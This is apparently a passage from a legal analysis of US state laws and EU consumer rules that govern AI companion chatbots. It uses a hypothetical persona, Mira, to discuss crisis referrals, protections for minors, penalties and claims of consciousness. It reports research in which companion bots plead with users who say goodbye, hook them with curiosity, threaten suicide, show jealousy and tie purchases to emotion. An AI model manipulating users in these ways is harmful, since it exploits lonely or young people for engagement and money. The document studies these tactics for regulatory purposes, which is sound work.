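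Hosted apps usually implement the protocol in the software around the model. A program checks each message before Mira receives it. If it finds signs of suicidal thinking, the app shows the user a crisis line, either beside Mira's reply or in place of it. The app also checks Mira's replies, because most of these laws also require measures against replies that encourage self-harm. Washington requires the protocol to cover eating disorders too. Oregon requires it to give the number and a link for the national 988 lifeline, though the company may instead offer a youth peer-support line to users it identifies as under 25.

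Oregon also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" to detect suicidal thoughts, and California requires such methods for measuring them. Neither state defines the phrase, but Colorado's August draft counts a method as evidence-based if researchers have validated it and tested its reliability and accuracy. Its examples include the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale and the ninth question of the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire.

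These examples are questionnaires, which don't fit a companion app well because it has to judge messages that users write for other reasons. The two founders could have the app ask the questions once something in a chat looks worrying, but they would still need a way to detect that. A home-made list of keywords would be hard to defend as evidence-based. They could instead license a detection program that its makers have tested on real conversations, and keep the test results.

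Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when real cases are rare. Suppose an app handles 5,000 messages a month, and ten of them express real suicidal thoughts. A detector that catches 90% of the real ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce nine correct alerts and about 50 false alarms, so about 15% of its alerts would be genuine. Role play probably makes this worse, since a user may write a tragic scene in which a character wants to die. Colorado's draft would have operators report what share of their referrals involved a real risk, and suggests that they explain how they distinguish such risk from figurative language.

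Oregon requires more when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a referral. The company must then use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how Mira intervenes further. The act does not define who has that expertise or require the company to employ a clinician. Two programmers could probably comply by paying a psychologist to write the procedure and review it from time to time. Letting the language model draft the procedure would be risky because the programmers could not judge whether it was sound.

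Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado and Georgia also require a procedure for repeated or severe signs of crisis. They say only Oregon's and Hawaii's laws refer even indirectly to clinical practice, and they include Hawaii's because it requires evidence-based methods. But California's law also requires them.

### Duties towards minors

The extra duties usually begin when the company knows, or ought to know, that a user is under 18. California's 2025 law applies them only if the company knows. Oregon's also applies them if the company has reason to believe the user is a minor, and Washington's applies them to any chatbot directed at minors. Avoiding knowledge by never asking users' ages is riskier in Oregon, because a user who mentions her homework every evening gives the company reason to believe she is a minor.

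Once the duties apply, most of these states restrict Mira's romantic behavior with minors. Washington, Oregon and Nebraska require reasonable measures against simulated romance with minors and against other techniques that foster dependence. SB 243 is much narrower and does not by itself bar Mira from telling a fifteen-year-old that she loves him. It requires an AI notice, reminders to take a break, and reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct.

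California will require more of operators from July 2027, when most of Adam's Law takes effect. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado* lists requirements for documented risk assessments, a published child safety policy, limits on advertising and data use, and default settings that only a parent can change. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the bills Governor Newsom signed also include limits on chatbot sessions.

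The founders might prefer to exclude minors altogether, but they would still have to identify which users are minors. Colorado requires operators to estimate users' ages. Under the August draft, operators may not rely solely on a user's own statement or make an identity document the only option. They would also have to reconsider their estimate when new signs appear, such as a user talking about school. Whether their method is commercially reasonable would depend partly on their size and finances, which is one of the few concessions to small companies in these rules.

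It would also turn off stored memory for minors by default. Unless a young user or a parent changed the setting, Mira would start each session with no memory of earlier ones, and many users would find her much less appealing.

### What counts as reasonable measures

Most of the duties towards minors ask for reasonable measures, which leaves the company guessing how much is enough. Colorado's draft gives the most detailed answer so far. To decide whether an operator has done enough to prevent simulated emotional dependence, the attorney general would consider whether it:

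- regularly tested its safeguards with realistic scenarios involving minors;
- checked that they still worked after a change of model or features;
- monitored conversations and acted on users' reports;
- promptly fixed the weaknesses it found.

The scenarios should test, for example, whether Mira claims to be in a romance with a child, asks the child to keep secrets from parents, or uses loneliness and guilt to prolong a chat.

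Two people could do a modest version of this, for example by writing fifty conversations in the voice of a fifteen-year-old, running them through the app, and saving the results. The condition about model changes would be the hardest for them to meet, because they would have to rerun the whole set after each change, and a small company using open-weight models can change models in minutes and often has reason to. The standard is stricter for sexual content involving minors. Operators must take all "technically feasible measures", and the draft lists not offering the service at all as one of the alternatives.

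Business groups and parents dislike these rules for opposite reasons. *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (Wilson, 2026) reports that parents objected to the words "reasonable" and "technically feasible" while the bill was before the legislature. They now want lawmakers to strengthen the act.

California has had the same argument. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) analyses a bill that would require operators to prevent sexual content for minors, not just take reasonable measures against it. TechNet and other industry groups replied that this would change the legal standard before anyone had seen how SB 243 worked. In 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companion chatbots for children if they were foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. He feared it could amount to a total ban. Connecticut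 has since adopted a similar rule, according to Tobey and colleagues.

For Mira's makers, the legal standard matters more than the list of forbidden replies, because nobody can guarantee what a language model will write over thousands of conversations. A small company can meet a duty to take reasonable measures by testing the model and fixing the problems it finds, but a strict duty to prevent certain replies might leave the company with no lawful way to admit minors.

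The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) objected that the bill's standards were vague, leaving courts to decide what "suggestive dialogue" and "excessive praise" mean. It proposed a defence for operators who tell users that the chatbot is an AI, maintain a crisis protocol and try to stop the chatbot from posing as human. Washington's final act keeps both phrases and does not include the defence.

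Colorado's rules still appear to be in draft in early December 2026. The legislature did not require the attorney general to write rules for chatbots, but the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* explains that he chose to write them to clarify the duties. His office issued a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) says the revision keeps the January 1, 2027, start date and expects the final text only shortly before then. He asked for at least twelve months between publication and enforcement.

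### Public reports

From July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. The report covers the number of crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year and their protocols for making them. Oregon requires a similar report on a public website by December 31 each year. Washington State requires operators to publish the protocol and the referral count on their website and in the app. New York and Nebraska require no report.

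A raw count of referrals from a small app is almost useless, because two referrals among 300 users could mean that hardly anyone was in distress or that the detector missed most of those who were. Colorado's draft addresses this by also requiring operators to report the total number of conversations and the accuracy of the referrals.

The draft also requires much more information, including users' ages by group, the number of reports that a user was a minor, and the average time the company took to resolve them. Operators with fewer than 500,000 monthly users form the lowest of five size tiers, but the draft gives them no shorter form. They would have 30 days to produce supporting records on request. The timetable looks like a mistake, because the first report is due on July 1, 2027, but must cover all of 2027.

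### Who can sue, and for how much

California and Oregon let injured users sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster. The penalties help fund suicide prevention. According to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*, the attorney general can act when an operator "has engaged in or is about to engage in" a breach, even if no user has been harmed.

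The Nebraska Legislature also ruled out private suits. The state's attorney general can seek at least $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator, as well as actual damages and the costs of the case. Washington enforces its companion law through its consumer protection act, which lets both the attorney general and private plaintiffs sue. Private plaintiffs must show an injury to their business or property, which might include a subscription fee but would not include distress alone.

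Suppose the app has 300 users, all in one state, and takes in $500 a month. An update accidentally removes the AI notice and the crisis referrals, and the founders don't discover this for 30 days.

In California, a user would have to show an "injury in fact", meaning a real, personal harm, that resulted from the breach. A missing notice alone will rarely be enough, since it did not harm her if she always knew that Mira was an AI. She has a better case if she told Mira she wanted to die, received no referral and then harmed herself, though she would still have to show that the harm resulted from the missing referral. Oregon also accepts a loss of money, so a user who paid for a subscription because she believed Mira was human could sue there.

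How much she could recover depends on what counts as a "violation", which neither state defines. Suppose she chatted on 20 days that month and received ten replies each day. If the whole lapse is one violation, she gets $1,000, which is two months of the app's revenue. She gets $20,000 if each day's session counts and $200,000 if each reply does, though a court would probably find the larger sum absurd for so small a company. Baker Botts warns of the same uncertainty in Oregon, and notes that a similar Illinois law on biometric data led to thousands of lawsuits and billions of dollars in settlements. The company might also have to pay her lawyers, whose fees could easily exceed $1,000.

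In New York, 30 days at the maximum rate would come to $450,000, regardless of the number of users. In Nebraska, a missing notice to adults might not be a violation, since the duty depends on whether Mira would mislead them. But if the attorney general could prove one violation for each of the 300 users, the penalty would be at least $300,000. Nebraska's $500,000 cap protects large companies far better than small ones, because it equals 83 years of this app's revenue but is trivial for a big platform.

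Colorado's act is part of its consumer protection law. Digital Watch's *Colorado targets AI chatbot safety* reported fines of up to $1,000 per occurrence in the bill as proposed. The attorney general has said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Mira's accidental 30-day lapse would seem safe under that policy. But Crenshaw points out that such a statement does not bind future enforcement decisions, and wants companies to have a formal chance to correct mistakes before enforcement.

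The nine laws that take effect in 2027 cannot be enforced yet. In September, Tobey and colleagues wrote that attorneys general and private plaintiffs were still filing cases over self-harm, violence and emotional dependency linked to chatbots, but did not connect any of these cases to the companion laws. A lawyer paid from damages also has little incentive to sue over an app that earns $6,000 a year.

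### Whether notices help

A notice that Mira is not human can correct a false belief, but many of her users never held that belief, because they chose her from a page of AI characters. People can also remain attached to a companion they know is software. The participants in *Large Language Lovers* who moved their companions to rival services must have understood that software was producing them, although the study did not test notices.

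A user's belief that Mira cares about her may matter more than any belief that Mira is human. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes an article by Robert Mahari and Pat Pataranutaporn, which reports that people who see or want caring motives in an AI use language that draws out caring replies, and that those replies strengthen the impression. The notice New York requires would not interrupt this cycle, because Mira can say she is not human and still say she loves the user.

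California's break reminder, which only minors receive, addresses how much they use a chatbot. The committee's analysis quotes a supporter of the bill citing MIT and OpenAI research that found heavy ChatGPT use correlated with more loneliness and emotional dependence. However, lonely people may simply chat more. The finding is some reason to pay attention to long sessions, but it doesn't show that a reminder would shorten them or that shorter sessions would reduce loneliness.

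Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminders can harm lonely users. Someone with no one else to confide in may be describing something painful when a banner appears, reminding her that she is not talking to a person. Three-hour reminders reach only the heaviest users, who may mostly be the people the reminders are most likely to hurt.

Defenders of reminders can reply that the same people are the most likely to forget that Mira is an AI, and that the Washington State Legislature had this confusion in mind, especially among minors. The company can also partly control the effect of the notice by wording it kindly and showing it permanently in a corner of the screen, so that it never interrupts a confession. New York's law requires a notification at set times, so the company would need to check whether a permanent label satisfies it.

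A company could test different notices on its own users, and under Colorado's draft such testing would count in favour of voice-only services in any assessment of how often they repeat the notice. But an app with 300 users that showed one version to half of them and another to the rest could reliably detect only a difference of about 16 percentage points or more, for example in the share who felt worse afterwards. Large platforms have enough users to measure much smaller effects.

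## How consumer protection law treats manipulative companion design

Mira can display an AI notice and still beg a user to stay. The state companion laws restrict that kind of pressure mainly for minors, so adults have to rely on general consumer protection law, which applies to almost anyone who sells something. In the United States, the main federal statute is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and the states have similar laws.

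A dark pattern is a design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make. Suppose the founders of Mira's hosted app use three: Mira pleads with users who say goodbye, she offers a paid upgrade in the middle of a love scene, and the company makes its subscription hard to cancel. A regulator could most easily act against the subscription practice. It would have the most trouble prosecuting the pleading, which is the most distinctive of the three.

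### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, which gives the software a chance to respond. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched real conversations for phrases such as "gtg" and "goodbye". These phrases appeared in 23.2% of chats with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of chats with two newer companions. The share passed 50% among the longest conversations.

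They then tested six popular apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with a character, and sent a scripted line such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers repeated this 200 times per app, and two people classified the replies. In five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) used at least one manipulative tactic. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced none, so a companion app can evidently respond to a goodbye without manipulation. No real user sent any of the test farewells, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells".

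To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a bot called Jessie. Each participant then sent a goodbye, received one of six replies at random, and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 US adults read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The neutral reply in that experiment was slightly different from Jessie's.

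| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| The bot grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| The bot complains that it never got an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
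| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The paper's headline claim that manipulation raises engagement "up to 14×" refers to the curiosity hook in the second row, although the averages in the table give a ratio closer to 16. The plea of need had a much smaller effect, keeping people about 26 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye. It also made readers far more inclined to quit the app, which the hook did not, so a company that cares only about engagement and retention would choose the hook.

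Most participants who answered a manipulative reply were still trying to leave. In about three quarters of 250 such conversations, the person said again that they were leaving, and in 43% they gave a polite or softened reply. Curiosity explained the effect of the hook, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Guilt and enjoyment explained neither. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hook worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen.

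However, all of these participants were paid to talk to a stranger. Guilt probably depends on an existing relationship, and nobody can tell from a 15-minute chat how "I need you" affects someone who has talked to Mira every night for a year.

A newer study, *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), comes closer to that situation but covers far fewer people. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, nearly all of them aged 18 to 25, and collected chat excerpts from most of them. One woman's companion threatened to kill himself if she left. Another kept asking a user whether she really loved him, and a third sent jealous notifications while its user was visiting her boyfriend. Chen and Hiniker call such tactics "relationship-based deceptive patterns" because the tactics exploit people's impulse to look after a relationship.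 The interviews show that companions do this, but they can't establish how often, since several participants came from online forums where they had already posted about their companions.

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) records 276 instances of dark patterns in five of the most popular companion apps, which the researchers tested from sign-up to cancellation in November 2025. When they told the characters that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character replied "Wait, please don't go!" and Replika's asked what was making them want to cancel. They sent only one such message per app. Their findings on payment rest on much more evidence and matter more for the legal tests.

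### Deception

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. The FTC (2016) later restated "material" as likely to affect what consumers do or decide about a product. The seller's intentions are irrelevant. If a company targets a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message, so an app's advertising to lonely people would be judged by how a reasonable lonely person would understand it.

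Mira's line "Please don't leave, I need you!" is a representation, and presumably a false one, but it is difficult to show that it misleads anybody. A user who knows that Mira is software may hear the line as dialogue, much as a cinema audience hears a declaration of love. Some users take such lines more seriously. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants asked her companion whether he would find her in the real world, and decided from his answer that he "probably really did love me". A regulator would want a survey of Mira's own users before relying on a remark like that. Mira's claim to be conscious raises the same problem more acutely.

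Materiality is easier to establish, since De Freitas and colleagues showed that such replies change what people do. But guilt was not why their participants stayed, and a polite answer to Mira does not prove that the user believed her. The curiosity hook looks more like an ordinary false promise, because it offers the user something for staying. The company could still argue that the promise is true, because the model will always invent one more thing for Mira to say.

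The legal treatment of the paid upgrade depends largely on what Mira promises. Rauh and colleagues found misleading claims about characters' abilities in three of the five apps, including claims of "infinite" memory, and Paradot promised paying users a "smarter, more emotionally aware" companion. If Mira says that Premium will let her remember everything, but it only gives her a larger context window, the company has made a false claim about a product. The FTC could treat it like a false claim about any other product, without taking a position on romantic relationships between people and AI.

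An accurate offer can also deceive users if they do not recognise it as advertising, which is the subject of the FTC's 2016 statement. A sales pitch that Mira delivers in her own voice, halfway through a love scene, might deceive users in this way. The founders could largely avoid this problem by putting the offer in a labelled box outside the chat.

A company deceives subscribers if it promises that they can cancel at any time and then hides how to do it, or if it leaves out terms that would have changed their minds. Rauh and colleagues found that four of the five apps lacked clear information about how to unsubscribe. Chen and Hiniker describe the FTC's permanent order against the dating company Match Group, which had used notices of fake admirers to sell subscriptions. The order restricts deceptive advertising and requires clearer disclosures and simpler cancellation.

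### Unfairness

A practice can be unfair even if it misleads nobody. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, the injury to consumers must be substantial, they must have had no reasonable way to avoid it, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. Congress wrote this test into the statute in 1994. According to an FTC account of the history, the test is so demanding because the agency had used its unfairness power in the 1970s to legislate against whatever it saw as a breach of public policy, which alarmed Congress. The agency then hardly used the power in the 1990s.

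The subscription meets all three conditions. Suppose Mira costs $12.49 a month, like Seewa AI's cheaper plan. A user who needs three months to work out how to cancel loses $37.47, and the FTC can add up small losses like this across many customers. The user could not reasonably have avoided the loss if the company hid the cancel button, and hiding it benefits only the company. Another federal law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, requires online sellers to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges.

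The upgrade costs users money too, but they can more easily avoid paying. If the screen shows the price and asks for confirmation, the company will argue that an adult read it and agreed. The FTC would have to show that the timing overrode the user's judgement, for example because Mira presented the purchase as a test of love. Evidence that the company deliberately linked emotion to payment would help. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had an AI boyfriend who blocked her whenever they quarrelled. She used up her free messages winning him back and then had to pay for more.

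It would be hard to show that the farewell causes the required substantial injury. Under the 1980 statement, emotional impact and other subjective harm are ordinarily not enough. Lost time is also weak evidence of injury. If all 300 users of Mira's app said goodbye once a day and each stayed an extra 26 seconds, they would lose a little over two hours a day in total. Users can also close the app, and participants who received the plea in the experiment left within 42 seconds on average.

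The case could still meet the substantial injury requirement in two ways. If the app limits free messages, as Seewa AI does, every reply that Mira coaxes out of a user brings the paywall closer, so her pleading costs the user money. Under the FTC's statement, unwarranted health and safety risks can also count as substantial injury, and a companion's suicide threat might well create such a risk for a fragile user.

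The company could not defend the pleading by arguing that Mira comforts people. The FTC usually weighs only the benefits of the practice in question, not those of the whole product, as it did in its case against Apple over in-app purchases. Mira's company would therefore have to show that users gain something from the pleading itself. Some users may benefit because they enjoy a dramatic character.

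Neither test depends on whether a person wrote the offending line. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether manipulative farewells come from the developers' prompts, from training for engagement, or from patterns the model learned in fine-tuning. The companion who threatened suicide was a character that another user had written, based on a figure in a novel who has a mental illness. A role-play model trained on romantic fiction could easily produce the same scene for Mira, and her founders would still have presented it to a paying customer.

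They could check for this by repeating the test of 200 scripted goodbyes, which would take about 1,000 model replies and cost around $4 at typical hosted inference prices.

### Washington's list of manipulative techniques

Section 5 leaves a small company to guess which lines of dialogue go too far. The Washington State Legislature was much more specific. The protections for minors in its companion law, in force from January 2027, list eight manipulative techniques:

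- prompting the user to come back for emotional support or companionship;
- excessive praise designed to create attachment or prolong use;
- imitating a romantic partnership;
- simulated distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to end a chat, cut down or delete the account;
- encouraging isolation from family and friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot;
- encouraging minors to keep things from their parents or other trusted adults;
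- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the minor needs to return often;
- asking for gifts or purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going.

Oregon's companion law also has a rule against simulated distress, and it too protects only minors.

Under Washington's list, a regulator who finds Mira pleading with a fifteen-year-old needs to prove only that the company knew the girl's age and failed to take reasonable measures, not that she believed Mira or suffered a substantial injury. The curiosity hook, the most effective tactic in the experiments, fits the list less clearly because "I want to say one more thing" expresses no distress. It might count as discouraging a break, and a court could also add it as a ninth technique, since the list only gives examples.

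Washington's general consumer protection act still covers adults, with the same problems of proof as under section 5. There is a good argument for extending some of the list to them too. The farewell experiments recruited adults with an average age in the forties, and the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed were nearly all young adults, so the tactics do not stop working when a user turns eighteen. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions let users end the relationship without resistance, and they do not limit this to minors.

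The obvious reply is that adults may choose what to read and whom to pretend to love. Extending the whole list would ban imitated romance, which is what most of Mira's customers are paying for. It would also affect other fiction that adults seek out. Linky, one of the apps that Rauh and colleagues examined, offers a category of possessive and obsessive lovers, and a jealous character who calmly wishes the user a pleasant evening doesn't fit that role. In the United States, a law restricting which emotions software companies' fictional characters may express to adults would also face a First Amendment challenge.

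This reply is convincing against most of the eight items but much weaker against two. A user who says she is leaving, or who is looking at a payment screen, has usually stepped out of the story to make a decision about the product. A rule for adults could cover only those moments, not the plot. It could require the app to accept a goodbye or a cancellation without argument and forbid it to present a purchase as a condition of the relationship. The rule would still need an exception for users who ask for a dramatic parting, and software will sometimes confuse a character leaving the room with a user leaving the app.

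### What regulators have done

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they run companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character.AI's owner, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they earn money from engagement, approve characters, and test for harm to children. The FTC issues orders of this kind to gather information for a study, without accusing the companies of wrongdoing.

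A year later the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) links the investigation to AI agents that had hacked outside websites. It does not mention companion apps or the earlier inquiry, so it gives no basis for treating the investigation as a result of that inquiry.

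In January 2025, advocacy groups including Tech Justice Law asked the FTC to act against the app Replika, alleging deceptive marketing and a design that encourages emotional dependence. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) says the complaint is 67 pages long and lists it beside a €5 million fine that Italy's data protection authority imposed on Replika's maker. The fine followed a finding that the company had broken privacy law, whereas anyone can send the FTC a complaint, and the agency does not have to answer it.

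The Texas attorney general opened an investigation of Meta and Character.AI in August 2025 over the marketing of chatbots as mental health tools, and Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026 under the state's consumer protection law. Families have also brought wrongful-death suits, which rest mainly on legal theories other than consumer protection.

Every company in these actions is far larger than Seewa AI, and none of the actions depends on the use of an open-weight model. Section 5 does not exempt small sellers, but an investigation takes lawyers months, and a regulator who has to choose will usually pick the app with millions of users over the one with 300. The FTC also has little to gain, because it generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of section 5. It can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. A founder who receives such an order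 may close the app and post Mira's card somewhere else.

The FTC has occasionally pursued small AI businesses. In 2024 it brought a case against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews, arguing that Rytr had given other people the means to deceive. That argument could in principle extend to someone who publishes a model trained to plead for money. But the FTC set its Rytr order aside in December 2025, so it is unlikely to bring such a case soon.

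### Manipulative design under EU consumer law

European law is better suited to Mira's farewells in one respect, because a regulator does not have to prove substantial injury. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading practices and aggressive ones, including undue influence that significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice. The practice must be likely to make consumers take a decision about a purchase or service that they would not otherwise have taken, and the European Commission's 2021 guidance counts continuing to use a service as such a decision. A plea that keeps people chatting could therefore fall under the ban even if it costs them no money, though 26 seconds would still be weak evidence of impaired freedom.

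The directive binds traders of any size, meaning people or companies acting for business or professional purposes. Noé Campo, who sells subscriptions to Seewa AI from Paris, is a trader. If his automated "I miss you" emails bring back users who would otherwise have stayed away, the French authorities could ask whether those emails amount to undue influence.

The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to use dark patterns, meaning interfaces designed to deceive or manipulate users, but this rule would rarely affect Mira. Under the act, an online platform is a service that stores and publishes material for its users, such as a site for sharing character files. An app with a single character that its own company wrote probably does not qualify. The act also exempts platforms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, and the rule does not apply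 to practices that the unfair practices directive or data protection law already covers.

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would close these gaps. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Article 10 would ban all traders, not just platforms, from using deceptive or manipulative interfaces. An annex would list designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could add to that list without new legislation. The proposal would also require traders to show the real-money value of items priced in virtual currency, which all five apps in Rauh and colleagues' study use.

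The proposal also includes an off switch for addictive features, according to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), and would make digital contracts easier to cancel, according to Telecompaper's *EU proposes Digital Fairness Act to protect online shoppers*. It would also expand the definition of a vulnerable consumer, which in the present directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity, to include any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a person's judgement. A recently widowed man who talks to Mira all night might meet the new definition, though he would not have met the old one.

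A cancel button is clearly part of an "interface" that the trader has designed, but it is unclear whether a sentence the model generates in conversation is too. For Mira's "please don't go", the answer may depend on whether the company put the line in her character card, knew about it, or merely failed to check. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) finds significant advances in the proposal but calls for clearer drafting, and it leaves open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough where AI agents are involved.

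None of this is law yet. Parliament and the Council of member states still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply only 12 months after it enters into force. The proposed fines are also poorly suited to tiny companies. In cross-border cases, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of a trader's turnover in the countries concerned. For Seewa AI, with revenue of about $1,200 a year, 4% would be $48 at most. But if nobody can establish the turnover, the maximum must be at least €2 million, so a founder who keeps no accounts could face a far higher maximum fine than one who does.

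### Personas that nobody sells

Section 5 and the European rules both apply to commercial activity. A student who writes Mira's character file, including the pleading, and gives it away under a username is unlikely to count as a trader under the European rules, and the FTC would struggle to connect her with commerce. That changes if she takes a share of a platform's revenue or sells a longer version of the file. The developer of a free app that earns money from advertising is also doing business.

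Volunteers who build a chat front end are in a similar position to the student. Commercial hosts of fine-tuned models sell a service, so they must describe it truthfully and let customers cancel. But a host that sells inference by the token may never have seen the character card that makes Mira beg, and it has made no promise to the user.

Consumer protection law covers some sellers who are hard to find. OpenCharacter's buyer is undisclosed, so a regulator would first have to learn the buyer's name, perhaps from a payment company or an app store. If a developer abroad takes payment in cryptocurrency and distributes the app from a personal website, there may be no such company to ask.

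Private local use involves no seller. If a man downloads Mira, writes "beg me to stay" into its character card and runs it on his own computer, the manipulation comes from his own instruction and affects only him.

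## When a persona's claim to be conscious breaks the law

Mira's card also has her say that she is conscious. Regulators can't check whether this is true, because there is no accepted test for whether a language model has experiences. Whether the claim breaks the law therefore depends mostly on whether Mira makes it within a story, Mira makes it to a user who has stopped the story and sincerely wants to know, or the company makes it in an advertisement.

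### Stories, sincere answers and advertisements

Suppose a user is playing out a romance on a space station, and Mira, playing the station's computer, says she has become conscious. The line describes a character, and a reasonable user would understand it that way, as she would in a film. The user may keep paying because she enjoys the scene, but people buy novels for the same reason. The FTC's deception test requires a practice likely to mislead, and this line misleads hardly anyone about the product.

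Then the user writes, "Stop the story for a minute. Are you actually conscious?" If Mira says yes, the reply is a factual claim about the software. It is harder to say whether a reasonable user would believe it. She knows that Mira is an AI, but not whether an AI can be conscious, and she may assume that the makers would not let Mira answer such a direct question falsely. If she believes that Mira would suffer or die, she may feel unable to cancel. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's interviews drew a similar conclusion about love from her companion's answer. A regulator would still need to know how many of Mira's users reason this way.

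A small company can easily create this problem by accident. If the character card includes an instruction never to break character, the model will probably give the scripted answer even when the user asks sincerely. Role players often use double brackets or the letters OOC, for "out of character", to show that a remark is outside the story, and the app could drop the persona when these appear. Many users won't use these marks, so the software would sometimes have to guess whether a question is part of the story.

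An advertisement is the easiest of these to challenge. If the download page calls Mira "the first conscious AI girlfriend", the company is making that claim outside any story, to attract customers. The FTC presumes that an express advertising claim matters to buyers. The founders could call it puffery, meaning vague praise that nobody takes literally. That defence might work for "Mira feels alive", but it would be much weaker if the page said the company's engineers had confirmed her consciousness.

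### False, unsubstantiated or neither

To prove the advertisement false, a regulator would have to show that Mira is not conscious. Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, writes in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. That helps the regulator, but the theories disagree about what consciousness requires, and the company could hire an expert to emphasise that disagreement.

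Rost also cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. This is a forecast about future systems, so it gives little support to a claim that a role-play model running on a gaming computer today is conscious. In April, Anthropic researchers reported that one of the company's models contains emotion-like representations that influence its behaviour, but they cautioned that the finding does not show whether language models feel anything.

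The regulator can more easily challenge the claim for lack of evidence. US advertising law requires a seller to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and Mira's founders have none. Mira says she is conscious because someone wrote that on her character card. If the founders changed the line to "Mira knows she has no inner life", the same model would produce that claim instead. Her words are therefore not evidence either way, and advertising her as conscious is unsubstantiated whether or not she is.

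The same reasoning applies to the fine-tuned model, because its maker chose training conversations in which the persona says she is conscious. A model that claimed to be conscious without such prompting would be a harder case. But it would still have learned from a great deal of writing in which people describe their experiences, so the company would need evidence beyond the claim itself.

When Mira says she is conscious as part of a story, the claim is neither false nor unsubstantiated, because nobody is asserting it. When she says it as a sincere answer, it is closer to a claim in an advertisement. A regulator could argue that the answer is misleading because it suggests that Mira or her makers know she is conscious, when they do not. The regulator would not have to prove that she has no experiences.

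### State rules on claims to be sentient

Oregon's and Nebraska's companion laws require operators to take reasonable measures to prevent chatbot statements that would lead a reasonable person to think they are dealing with a human, "including" explicit claims that the chatbot is "sentient or human". These rules protect only minors. Idaho's *Senate Bill No. 1297* (2026) has nearly the same wording as Nebraska's act, and Georgia's *Senate Bill 540* (2026) refers to claims to be "sentient or a natural person", again only for minors. According to MultiState, most states with companion laws require measures to keep chatbots from claiming to minors that they are human or sentient.

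Suppose a fifteen-year-old uses an app that permanently displays the label "Mira is an AI", and the company lets Mira tell him that she is conscious. Whether this breaks the law depends on how the word "including" in the law is read. On a narrow reading, a claim to be sentient counts only if it would make a reasonable person think Mira was human. It would not do so with the label in view, so the company has complied. On a wide reading, the legislature has decided that such claims count whatever the label says.

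The wide reading fits the Oregon and Nebraska laws better. Both already require operators to tell minors that the chatbot is an AI, so on the narrow reading this rule would add very little. The same list of examples also includes role-played romance between adults and minors, and legislators are very unlikely to have meant to allow that whenever the screen shows an AI label.

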